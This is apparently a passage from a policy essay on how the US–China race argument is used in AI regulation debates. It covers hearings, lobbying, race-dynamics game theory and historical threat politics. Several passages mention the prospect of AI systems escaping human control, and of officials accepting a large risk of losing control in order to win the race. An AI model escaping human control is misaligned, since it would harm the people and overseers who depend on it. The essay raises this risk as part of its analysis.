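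Amodei himself had given much the same answer in 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri recounts. He could reasonably have changed his mind by 2026, since AI had become far more capable, and his 2026 proposal included other countries to try to deal with the problem he had raised. But a legislator who had been persuaded in 2023 that slowing down would help China had no obvious reason to change their mind when Amodei did.

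### Who tells the race story, and whether it holds up

In "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace how technology companies have used the race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote Transformer's history of the race story, which draws heavily on this paper.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in an earlier paper that the race began as a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the strong versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his further point that many of the story's most prominent promoters stand to benefit from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated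 a foreign threat.

This research is good evidence of who told the story and what they wanted, but much weaker evidence that the story changed any particular decision, because companies lobby in many ways at once. A claim can also be true even if a company profits from it.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how the argument comes up between legislators and companies in six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in keeping with American values. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

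Some of the nationalist arguments were about staying ahead. William Dally of Nvidia told senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, instead warned against copying China's state-driven approach and adopting the kind of regulations it had put in place.

The first argument is that American rules are dangerous because China will race ahead without such limits, and the second is that they are suspect because China has so many rules of its own. These arguments don't fit together well, since China has less to gain from American rules if it regulates its own companies heavily. An advocate who hears both from the same person could ask which one that person believes.

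Leach also found that opponents of a pause could argue against it without invoking China. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't expect a pause because AI was like a gold rush. Dally said the genie was already out of the bottle.

Her method can show that these ideas came up, but not how much they mattered. She is openly critical of the industry and picked out the themes by reading the testimony with the industry's influence in mind. She also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but 21 people testified, so the industry's exact share of the witnesses is unclear.

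Abiri thinks the opponents' argument would be wrong even if the race were real. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to get ahead in AI. He thinks it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and moving faster makes the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that an advantage that disappears so quickly isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. But Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, cites a similar figure from a later Stanford report, a gap of 2.7%, as a sign that China is catching up fast. A small gap can therefore be used to argue either that the lead isn't worth protecting or that there is no time to lose.

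Abiri argues that rules don't necessarily slow companies down, because clear ones can reduce uncertainty, and he points out that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulation always does damage, but it is little help in judging a particular AI bill.

Abiri's best argument is that abandoning rules such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders would make everyone less safe. If an American company released a model that helped a small group make a biological weapon, the company's lead over its Chinese rivals would not help the people who died. Abiri says such rules would make such an attack less likely.

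This argument holds even if America's lead is large and lasting. It is a strong answer to someone who wants no oversight at all, but many legislators who vote against a testing bill don't oppose all oversight. They may just think this bill would do too little good for the time it takes.

Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. His arguments don't depend on that, but a legislator's staff might well notice it before reading them.

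### What the opponents get right

Some opponents of regulation would make the same argument even if they had no money at stake. Transformer criticizes the race story but allows that some of the people who tell it are true believers with legitimate concerns. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that China is increasingly outperforming the United States and its allies, partly because it exports cheap technology, and that without major changes the world will likely become more authoritarian. Someone who believes this has a serious reason to worry about a rule that slows American companies, even one that makes their models safer.

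Critics of the race story accept part of the China argument. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that the competition with China and the risks are both real. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress, according to Capelouto, that China was running several AI races at once and that the United States should respond with export controls, help for data centres and support for open-source models. None of this requires the United States to reject safety tests, but it does mean that advocates can't dismiss the China argument as a lobbyist's invention.

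Rules can also impose real costs. A company that sells a model across the country could have to follow a different law in each state, and a start-up can't afford as many lawyers as Google can. When Altman told the Senate in 2023 that new laws shouldn't stop smaller companies and researchers from innovating, he was raising a real problem, even though his own company was large.

David Sacks has complained that Biden's executive order on AI hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". American law doesn't bind most Chinese companies, but "hamstrung" is a strong word for the effect of an order that mainly asked developers for reports. His complaint would be fairer about a rule that could keep a finished American model off the market for months.

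His point that a worried company can slow down on its own is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on China. If Anthropic believes its next model is too dangerous, it can hold the model back. But its customers could then go to a less careful competitor, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for testing, since courts act after the damage is done, and a big enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

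### When the suspicion falls on advocates

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on Capitol Hill about the existential threat from AI. Participants included the Chinese scientists Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. The event used the shared-danger frame, presenting AI as a threat to both countries.

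Much of the response was about the guests. Conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Rosen reports that the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's approach "dangerous" and a "fantasy".

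By November, Bessent was describing his own government's dialogue with China as a way to exchange testing methods. Officials in Washington could evidently discuss AI safety with China without being disgraced, at least if they worked for a president who also promised to beat China.

Sanders was also an easy target because in March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. Kelly, of the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to make Americans stop building data centres, and that legislators like Sanders were "walking right into it". He later wrote that Beijing "cannot out-build us, so it is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves".

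Some investors went further and suggested that China might be paying for the opposition. On the podcast All-In, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem like there might be a campaign with funding from the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that the theory was spreading among wealthy people in Silicon Valley "despite a lack of evidence".

Experts told Capelouto that it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition. The only one he names on this point is Samm Sacks of New America, the critic of the race story. She said that Chinese state media tend to use arguments Americans are already having, and were probably "riding that wave".

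A month later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, the users had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories.

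Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI placed the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI needs data centres and its president helps pay for Leading the Future, so it had a reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach. That makes its finding of almost no reach more believable.

The accounts were real, but nothing suggests that they caused the opposition. People who live near data centres had complained about electricity prices on their own. The operations in OpenAI's report were about electricity, tariffs and OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI doesn't describe any accounts that called for safety tests or warned about losing control of AI, so its report doesn't support the idea that people who do so are repeating Chinese propaganda.

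Politicians and commentators drew different conclusions from the report. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres and that Beijing was exploiting them, according to Madhyamam. Rosen wrote that China had interfered in the debate and that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were giving China "unwitting assistance", but he also concluded that the campaign seemed to have had little effect.

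The word "unwitting" makes this accusation very hard to answer. Rosen doesn't need to show that Sanders took money or instructions from anyone, only that China might like the result. An advocate who proves that nobody in Beijing pays her still hasn't answered the accusation, because she can't prove that nobody there would be pleased if her bill passed.

### Whether advocates make the charge stronger

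An advocate who starts with China encourages a legislator to judge AI policy by whether it helps China. Her opponents can then use that standard against her bill. If she later asks for a treaty or joint research with Chinese scientists, opponents can quote her own claim that China is the threat.

It may also matter that legislators don't expect to hear about a race with China from an advocate of regulation. They know that Nvidia and OpenAI have products to sell. If someone who wants to regulate those companies agrees that America is in a race, a legislator may decide the point is settled.

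But opponents of regulation didn't need advocates to teach them this argument. Cruz warned about China in 2016 and Zuckerberg in 2018, and by 2025 companies were citing the rivalry in support of nearly everything they asked for. If every advocate had stopped mentioning China in 2025, Johnson could still have said what he said in September 2026. One more advocate who mentions China probably adds very little to the opponents' case.

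Silence about China doesn't protect advocates either. Sanders was calling for cooperation when his critics accused him of helping Beijing. Amodei had argued for years that America must stay ahead of China, and Sacks accused him and Altman of business motives, namely wanting a cartel and fearing lawsuits. A record of being tough on China may therefore protect an advocate from seeming to side with it.

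The two men differ in too many other ways to say so with confidence. Sanders is a socialist who wanted to halt data centres and had invited two scientists from Beijing, while Amodei runs one of the companies that America is counting on to win. Trump's warning to "Treasonists" and "Traitors" didn't name anyone, so it may have included Amodei.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether advocates who invoke China strengthen the charge that regulation helps Beijing. In such a test, some legislators would hear about China from an advocate, and others would hear a plain account of the risk. Both groups would then hear an opponent say that the bill helps Beijing, and the researcher would compare how many in each group abandoned it. For now, the claim rests on reasoning about what legislators might remember and on the examples of a few public figures whose critics had plenty of other reasons to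 attack them.

The risk also depends on which version of the China argument an advocate uses and what she asks for. An opponent will struggle to argue that her bill helps China if she warns that China could steal a model and asks for better security. But if she says that America is in a race and asks for a rule that could hold back an American model, he can cite the race as a reason to reject the rule.

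## Whether talk of a race makes a race more likely

When a member of Congress says that America must beat China to advanced AI, officials in Beijing can hear it too. Some critics of the China argument think such statements could start the race they describe.

In their account, advocates and companies persuade American officials that losing to China would be a catastrophe. The officials then accept less testing because a delay seems more dangerous than a faulty system. Chinese officials see the Americans hurrying, decide that waiting is too risky, and push Chinese companies to hurry. American officials then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

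An advocate's words do this damage only if every step in the chain happens. Respectable theory supports the whole chain, and there is some evidence that fear of losing makes people less careful, but very little that Beijing has changed course because of what Americans said.

### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up racing even if neither wants to harm the other. Suppose the United States builds a powerful AI system to find and fix weaknesses in its own computer networks. The same system could find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese officials can't check what the Americans intend, and if they wrongly assume the best, an attack could shut down their power grid. So they build a similar system for their own defence, and now the Americans have the same worry. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps each country takes to protect itself leave both with more to fear.

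With AI, each side also has trouble telling how strong the other is. Matthew Rendall and colleagues point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that methods for measuring its abilities are imprecise. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what the models inside it can do. Officials therefore have to guess how advanced their rival is, and cautious officials will guess high.

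The dilemma gets worse if losing would be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains why some people think it would be. At some point, AI systems would do most of the work of improving AI, so whoever got there first would keep pulling ahead. The leader could then use AI to invent weapons and defences that made its rivals' forces useless, perhaps even their nuclear ones. Anyone who believes this will fear falling even a few months behind.

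But the leader could do this only if it kept control of its own systems. An advocate who says that America must get there first assumes that America could control what it built, even though she doubts it.

Some American writing about the race could sound threatening in Beijing. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei hoped that the democracies' lead in AI might bring about an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but for the Chinese Communist Party it was the year the Soviet Union broke up.

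Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose a race, that the race might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of AI. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that leaders are likely to dismiss as science fiction. They worry more about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could become the site of a crisis for other reasons.

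### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned part of this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has four ingredients:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (s) is how careful the team is, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. It is also the probability that the AI works as intended if that team wins. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster.
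- A team's score is c − s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. If talk of a race makes losing seem worse, it raises enmity.

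Suppose there are only two teams, America with a capability of 0.7 and China with 0.5, and both know these numbers. America would like to be completely safe, but China could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, so America has to consider when China would want to do that.

If America's safety level is s, China can win with a safety level just below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.2 to China, because that is its chance of success. Letting America win is worth (1 − e) × s to China. China will hold back as long as winning is worth no more than that, which is true when s is no higher than 0.2 ÷ e.

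With a low enmity of 0.2, America can choose complete safety, since its lead of 0.2 divided by the enmity is 1. China could win by lowering its safety to 0.8, but that would be worth 0.8 to it, the same as an American success, so it has nothing to gain. The chance of a disaster is therefore zero.

With a high enmity of 0.8, the highest safety America can choose and still win is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If America chose a safety of 0.5, China could win with a safety of almost 0.3, and would do so because letting America win would be worth only 0.1 to it.

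The chance of a disaster rose from zero to 75% between these two cases only because losing seemed worse. Each country's ability to build AI stayed the same.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the enmity that matters in this example is China's, because China's dread of an American victory limits America's caution when both sides know who is ahead. By this reasoning, making Americans more afraid of China does little harm unless it also makes China more afraid of America. A warning about Chinese spies seems less likely to do that than a promise of permanent American dominance.

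The size of the lead matters as much as enmity. If America's lead were 0.4, it could choose a safety of 0.5 even at an enmity of 0.8. This supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for staying ahead. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. They reply that the government would have to want to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want.

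Policies such as chip controls may increase both America's lead and China's enmity. If controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, America's safety would stay at 0.5.

### What the result depends on

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across all the capabilities that teams might have. The table applies their formulas to two teams. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When μ is 10, capability counts for ten times as much.

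| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 0.2 | μ = 1, e = 0.8 | μ = 10, e = 0.2 | μ = 10, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 44% | 63% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 19% | 59% | 2% | 8% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, but it adds much less risk when teams can't gain much by cutting corners. In the right half of the table, quadrupling enmity adds at most six percentage points of risk.

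Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules would shorten America's lead by only a few days, which suggests that the real world might be more like the right half. But he counted only tests and paperwork. Making a model that deserves to pass the tests could take much longer, and a company that skipped this work might gain a lot of time.

Taking the percentages literally would be a mistake. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is 1, for example, the formula gives a risk of about a third even as enmity approaches zero, which is hard to believe of two teams that barely care who wins.

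Several other assumptions make the modelled race more dangerous than a real one might be. Only one team can win the prize. Two countries that could both build useful AI and live with each other's would have less reason to cut corners. The teams also can't make a deal or inspect each other, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more care than competition would otherwise allow.

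In other ways, the model may be too optimistic. In the model, every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, whereas real officials may not believe in the danger at all. Teams also can't respond to a rival by spending more to increase their capability, for example by building data centres, so the model leaves out the part of the critics' story in which China starts a crash programme.

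Armstrong and colleagues also take the level of enmity as given. They calculate what happens if it is higher, but they don't study whether a speech in Congress would raise it.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. If two countries have equal scores and one raises its score by 0.2 by taking fewer precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when decisiveness is 1, and to 88% when decisiveness is 10.

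Governments have little reason to take risks for the smaller improvement. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect countries to be more careful early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and to cut corners as they get close to the goal. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. Scientists in several countries openly published important results on nuclear fission until around 1940, when American scientists began to hide theirs.

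Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on decisiveness, meaning how far small differences in capability, rather than luck, decide the race. When luck matters a lot, the race is safer if both sides know each other's capabilities, because a country that is far behind can see that it has little chance of winning and so has less reason to gamble. Openness is more dangerous when small differences decide the race, because two countries that know they are close will both cut corners.

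This complicates the advice to be honest about how far ahead America is. Telling China that it is far behind might discourage a race if it believed the claim and thought it couldn't catch up, but saying that the two countries are about even could encourage one, even if the claim were true.

The newer model still supports the critics on enmity, because in it more enmity never makes countries more careful, whatever they know about each other. The danger can also grow when the losing side's tests could cause a disaster too, because each country then benefits less from its own caution. If one country minds disasters less than the other, both become less careful.

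But enmity in this model can rise for two different reasons. One is that the countries are already rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States wouldn't have taken the same risks to build the bomb if its competitor had been Britain. The other is that the technology is so powerful that losing would hurt no matter who won. Even bitter rivals wouldn't take a great risk to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. AI could therefore become more dangerous as it becomes more useful, even if no one invokes China.

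A bigger lead may also help less than the earlier example suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a bigger lead makes a race safer if enmity is low but more dangerous if enmity is high.

They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can add to the risk by making governments overestimate what they would gain by cutting corners. In 2023 they gave the excitement about language models as an example, but they thought then that human-level AI was decades away, and some of what they called hype would look more reasonable by late 2026. Even an accurate warning that AI is advancing quickly could lead governments to take the same risks, which is awkward for advocates who want to give one.

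### Does fear of losing make people careless?

During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the American government to delay to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, some members still worried until after the first test.

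Some writers think the US government pressed ahead with the Manhattan Project partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein had urged the United States to act, and he later said he wouldn't have done so if he had known the Germans would fail. The project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

This is a good example of people accepting a risk because they feared a rival who turned out not to be close. But Nazi Germany was dangerous, so Einstein had reason to fear it even without talk of a race.

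Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have both promoted the race with China, warned in 2025, writing with Dan Hendrycks, that officials could come to accept too much risk. They recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and said similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues quote the passage to support their own case against racing.

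Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say something like this is already happening in military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups use the race with China, along with talk of existential risk, to justify standards that engineers wouldn't accept for other dangerous systems. In their view, the people selling the technology, rather than elected officials and regulators, decide how much risk is acceptable.

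They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, he developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power had to be. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. Evidently, America could still debate safety in quantitative terms while competing with an enemy.

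The comparison makes Cold War standards look a little better than they were, because Starr's limit was for power stations, not bombs. Khlaaf and Myers West show that people use the race to argue for lower standards, but not that they would have kept higher ones without it. A general who wants a new AI system, or a company that wants to sell him one, has other reasons to hurry.

Hurrying may be especially dangerous just after AI gains a new ability, before anyone has had time to find out how it fails. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes a 2018 report by Geist and Lohn that calls this time a "break-in period", and warns that intense competition can lead governments to deploy systems before it has passed.

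### What China says it is building

If American talk had already started a race, China's plans might show it. Ted Cruz warned at a congressional hearing about losing AI leadership to China eight months before China published its 2017 plan for AI, but his warning probably didn't prompt the plan. Two earlier events may have had more influence. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and that October the Obama administration published its own plan for AI research.

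The 2017 plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that other major countries have strategies for it, so Chinese planners were watching their rivals. But they could see what those rivals were building and funding, so they didn't have to rely on what American politicians said about China.

The plan isn't obviously about superintelligence, either. It set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry by 2030, which is an ordinary goal for industrial policy, and it called for laws and ethical rules. The government's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, and doesn't mention AGI.

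Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, and DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence. But a company can pursue AGI for the money, as American ones do, so these ambitions don't show that the Chinese state has decided to beat the United States to AGI.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. Both points are reasonable, though a secret programme would be designed to leave few public signs. (The Soviet biological weapons programme operated from closed cities that most maps didn't show.)

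Western writing about the race does reach China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese articles and online posts about four Western essays:

- Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which calls for a Manhattan Project for AI
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which argues that countries may deter each other from building superintelligence
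- "AI 2027", a scenario about a race between the two countries
- Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", about the risks of powerful AI

Of the Chinese sources, 85% took no position on the four essays' claims. Only 43% mentioned competition between the two countries, although it is a central theme of all four essays. This suggests that the essays did not provoke a nationalist reaction, which should have been easy to find.

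Some publishers removed the passages about China. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A widely read account on the messaging app WeChat shortened "AI 2027" and left out everything about China. Editors probably censored themselves, since the original essays were freely available in China, though they may also have thought that their readers were more interested in the technology.

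Many Chinese readers therefore learned that AI could escape human control, but not that some Americans wanted to use it to defeat China. That might encourage caution, and AI Frontiers suggests that Western writers could influence how Chinese developers think about risk.

However, officials can read the originals, and their reaction matters most here. The only state-affiliated coverage came from a state media outlet, which picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank, which discussed another. The author took this as a sign that the government had no coherent story about advanced AI. That seems fair for published material up to the spring of 2026, but Chinese leaders could have discussed the essays privately.

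### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress in its 2024 report was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The commission's report contains no evidence for his claim. It is 793 pages long and mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommend the American programme. Its discussion of China's aims is mostly about building an AI industry that American restrictions can't cripple.

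The report also makes some basic mistakes. It refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model rather than a company. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as people across all kinds of thinking, but then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Because these are different standards, Congress would have had trouble knowing when the programme had succeeded.

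None of this, including the mistakes about ChatGPT, proves that China wasn't racing, and Helberg may have had reasons that didn't appear in the report. But a commission that wants its country to start a race should be able to show that the other side is already racing, or explain why the country should race anyway. The claim that China was racing resembled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that didn't exist.

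The recommendation is a very clear example of race talk, because an official American body proposed a crash programme and named China as the reason. If words alone could make Beijing speed up, this recommendation should have done so.

DeepSeek released a strong model within weeks of the recommendation, but it must have been working on the model before then. The AI+ Initiative came nine months after the recommendation and did not mention AGI, which is weak evidence that Beijing wasn't very alarmed. Chinese officials may also have noticed that the commission's recommendations to Congress aren't binding.

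### Talk, or chips and money?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous whether or not a race existed. If there was no race, such talk might help start one and make governments less willing to work together. If a race did exist, it could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took this further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which traced the race story almost entirely to the American side. He didn't argue that such a race would always be a fiction. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he thinks AI could at some point become capable enough for a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. A government would have the strongest reason to race at that point, so he worries that people will treat the situation as a race before they need to.

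Rendall and colleagues agree that China could feel forced into a race if the story of a race catches on. They recommend that the United States do more safety research and share what it learns, since no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

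The case for their view is mostly theoretical. The security dilemma makes it plausible that threatening talk could alarm China, but they can't point to a Chinese decision that such talk has changed. They also think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If officials in Beijing do, a speech about winning the race to build it probably won't worry them much.

The alternative view is that the race has causes that advocates can do little about. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though they expect to be worse off on average if they succeed. Racing can be rational for a firm that expects a competitor to build AGI anyway, because if it stayed out it would face the danger without any of the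 profit.

In this model, firms race even without mutual hostility or speeches about China. Dividing the industry's resources among more firms also makes the race faster and more dangerous. This suggests that rivalry between American companies could cause much of the same trouble even if China had no AI industry. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) similarly concludes that rational competitors will often be very reckless with any technology that could cause a catastrophe but gives its owner a big advantage.

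Governments react to actions as well as words. When the United States limited sales of advanced chips in 2022, Chinese companies lost access to equipment they needed, and softer language would not have restored it. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball. The more Washington tries to hold back Chinese AI, the harder Beijing looks for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly including over Taiwan.

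The Cold War offers an example for each side. The American government knew in the 1950s that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in his own. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this changed when the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite went up four months later. In that case the United States was responding to a Soviet action rather than to talk. But Soviet boasts about missile production in the same period helped cause an American build-up, so empty talk can sometimes be enough to provoke a response.

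Neither view is complete. Talk of a race can lead to policies, and Beijing can respond to the policies even if it ignores the talk. Chip controls are the obvious example, although the officials behind them didn't need advocates to put pressure on Congress. If an advocate's warning about China did help pass a bill to tighten the controls, she would be partly responsible for any escalation that followed, however carefully she had worded the warning.

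Talk of a race can also speed up only one side. President Trump's permitting law may lead to more American data centres even if Beijing ignores the talk. But the data centres already had powerful support from the companies and from people who expected to profit, so talk of a race probably just made them easier to build.

The same interests can work against a race. Rendall and colleagues note that an American government determined to race would hardly have kept relaxing its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The administration argued that these sales would help America win, but the sales also made money for Nvidia and the Treasury.

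This suggests that an advocate's choice of words matters less than what she asks for. She can cite Chinese spies to justify guarding American models against theft without giving China much new to fear. But if she proposes building superintelligence first and using it to secure permanent dominance, China has a good reason to hurry, even if she never mentions China.

### Evidence that could settle it

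The best evidence would be records of why Chinese leaders made their decisions, which outsiders may not see for decades. If the leaders had ordered faster work on AGI and cited American speeches, the critics would have a strong case. Talk of a race would look less important if they mostly cited chip shortages, foreign models and economic growth.

In the meantime, researchers could compare how Chinese policy and spending on advanced AI changed after the chip controls of October 2022, which were a major action, and after the commission's 2024 recommendation, which was only talk. A sharp change after the controls and almost none after the recommendation would suggest that Beijing responds more to what America does than to what it says. The comparison would be messy, though, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls, which gave China another reason to spend more.

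A change in tone could also help show how much talk matters. If the new dialogue on AI brought friendlier language, and China then became more willing to share safety research or disclose what its companies were testing, talk might matter a good deal. Talk would probably matter less if nothing changed until Washington relaxed the chip controls.

Researchers could test one step directly with an experiment. Each Chinese AI expert would read about an American official who promises to win the race, one who warns of a danger to both countries, or one who announces new chip restrictions, and then say whether China should put speed or safety first. GovAI tried something similar with Americans in 2018. In China, the most important people to ask are the advisers and engineers whose opinions reach the country's leaders, but they may not feel free to answer honestly.

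American companies could publish how long they test each model before release. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter after a Chinese competitor releases a strong model, after an American one does, or after both. If it shortens just as much after American releases, the companies would probably keep shortening it even if everyone in Washington stopped talking about China.

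## What happened when earlier causes were presented as security threats

The full effects of the China argument on AI policy may take years to appear. Earlier campaigns that presented a cause as a matter of national security are old enough for historians to compare what their leaders asked for with what they got.

*The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, looks at several such campaigns and distinguishes threat inflation from threat emphasis, which can be hard to tell apart from outside. Threat inflation means knowingly exaggerating a danger to persuade people. Threat emphasis means appealing to fear of a danger that the speaker sincerely believes is enormous. Rosenberg, who has worked in the White House, the State Department and the Senate, thinks politicians should never inflate a threat. But she warns that speakers can lose control of honest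 emphasis too, because other people can use the fear for their own purposes.

An advocate who brings up China to win votes for safety tests may believe everything she says about Chinese spies but want the tests for other reasons. Rosenberg calls this linkage, which means using an outside threat to build support for a goal that is only loosely related to it.

### Truman's appeal for Greece and Turkey

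In February 1947 the British government told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. Greece was fighting communist guerrillas, and President Harry Truman wanted the United States to take over the aid. His earlier appeals for aid to Europe had focused on hunger and reconstruction and had not persuaded a public tired of war.

On 27 February, Truman and his two senior diplomats, George Marshall and Dean Acheson, met the leaders of Congress. Rosenberg's doctoral thesis, *Ideo-Affective Politics and the Construction of U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), reconstructs the meeting from an official's notes and later accounts. Marshall outlined the trouble in Greece and Turkey, and the leaders barely reacted. Then Acheson, by most accounts, described communist pressure all over the world and compared the times to the rivalry between Rome and Carthage. This shook the leaders,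 who promised to support Truman if he spoke to the public just as frankly.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, supposedly told Truman that he would have to "scare the hell out of the American people". He may have said something like this, but the quotation isn't reliable. The historian Denise Bostdorff, whom Rosenberg cites, found that it seems to come from a 1956 book by Eric Goldman, and Vandenberg didn't record it in his private papers. The Council on Foreign Relations repeats the line as fact. The Los Angeles Times (1997) printed a version in which he promised his support "if you will say that to the Congress and the country".

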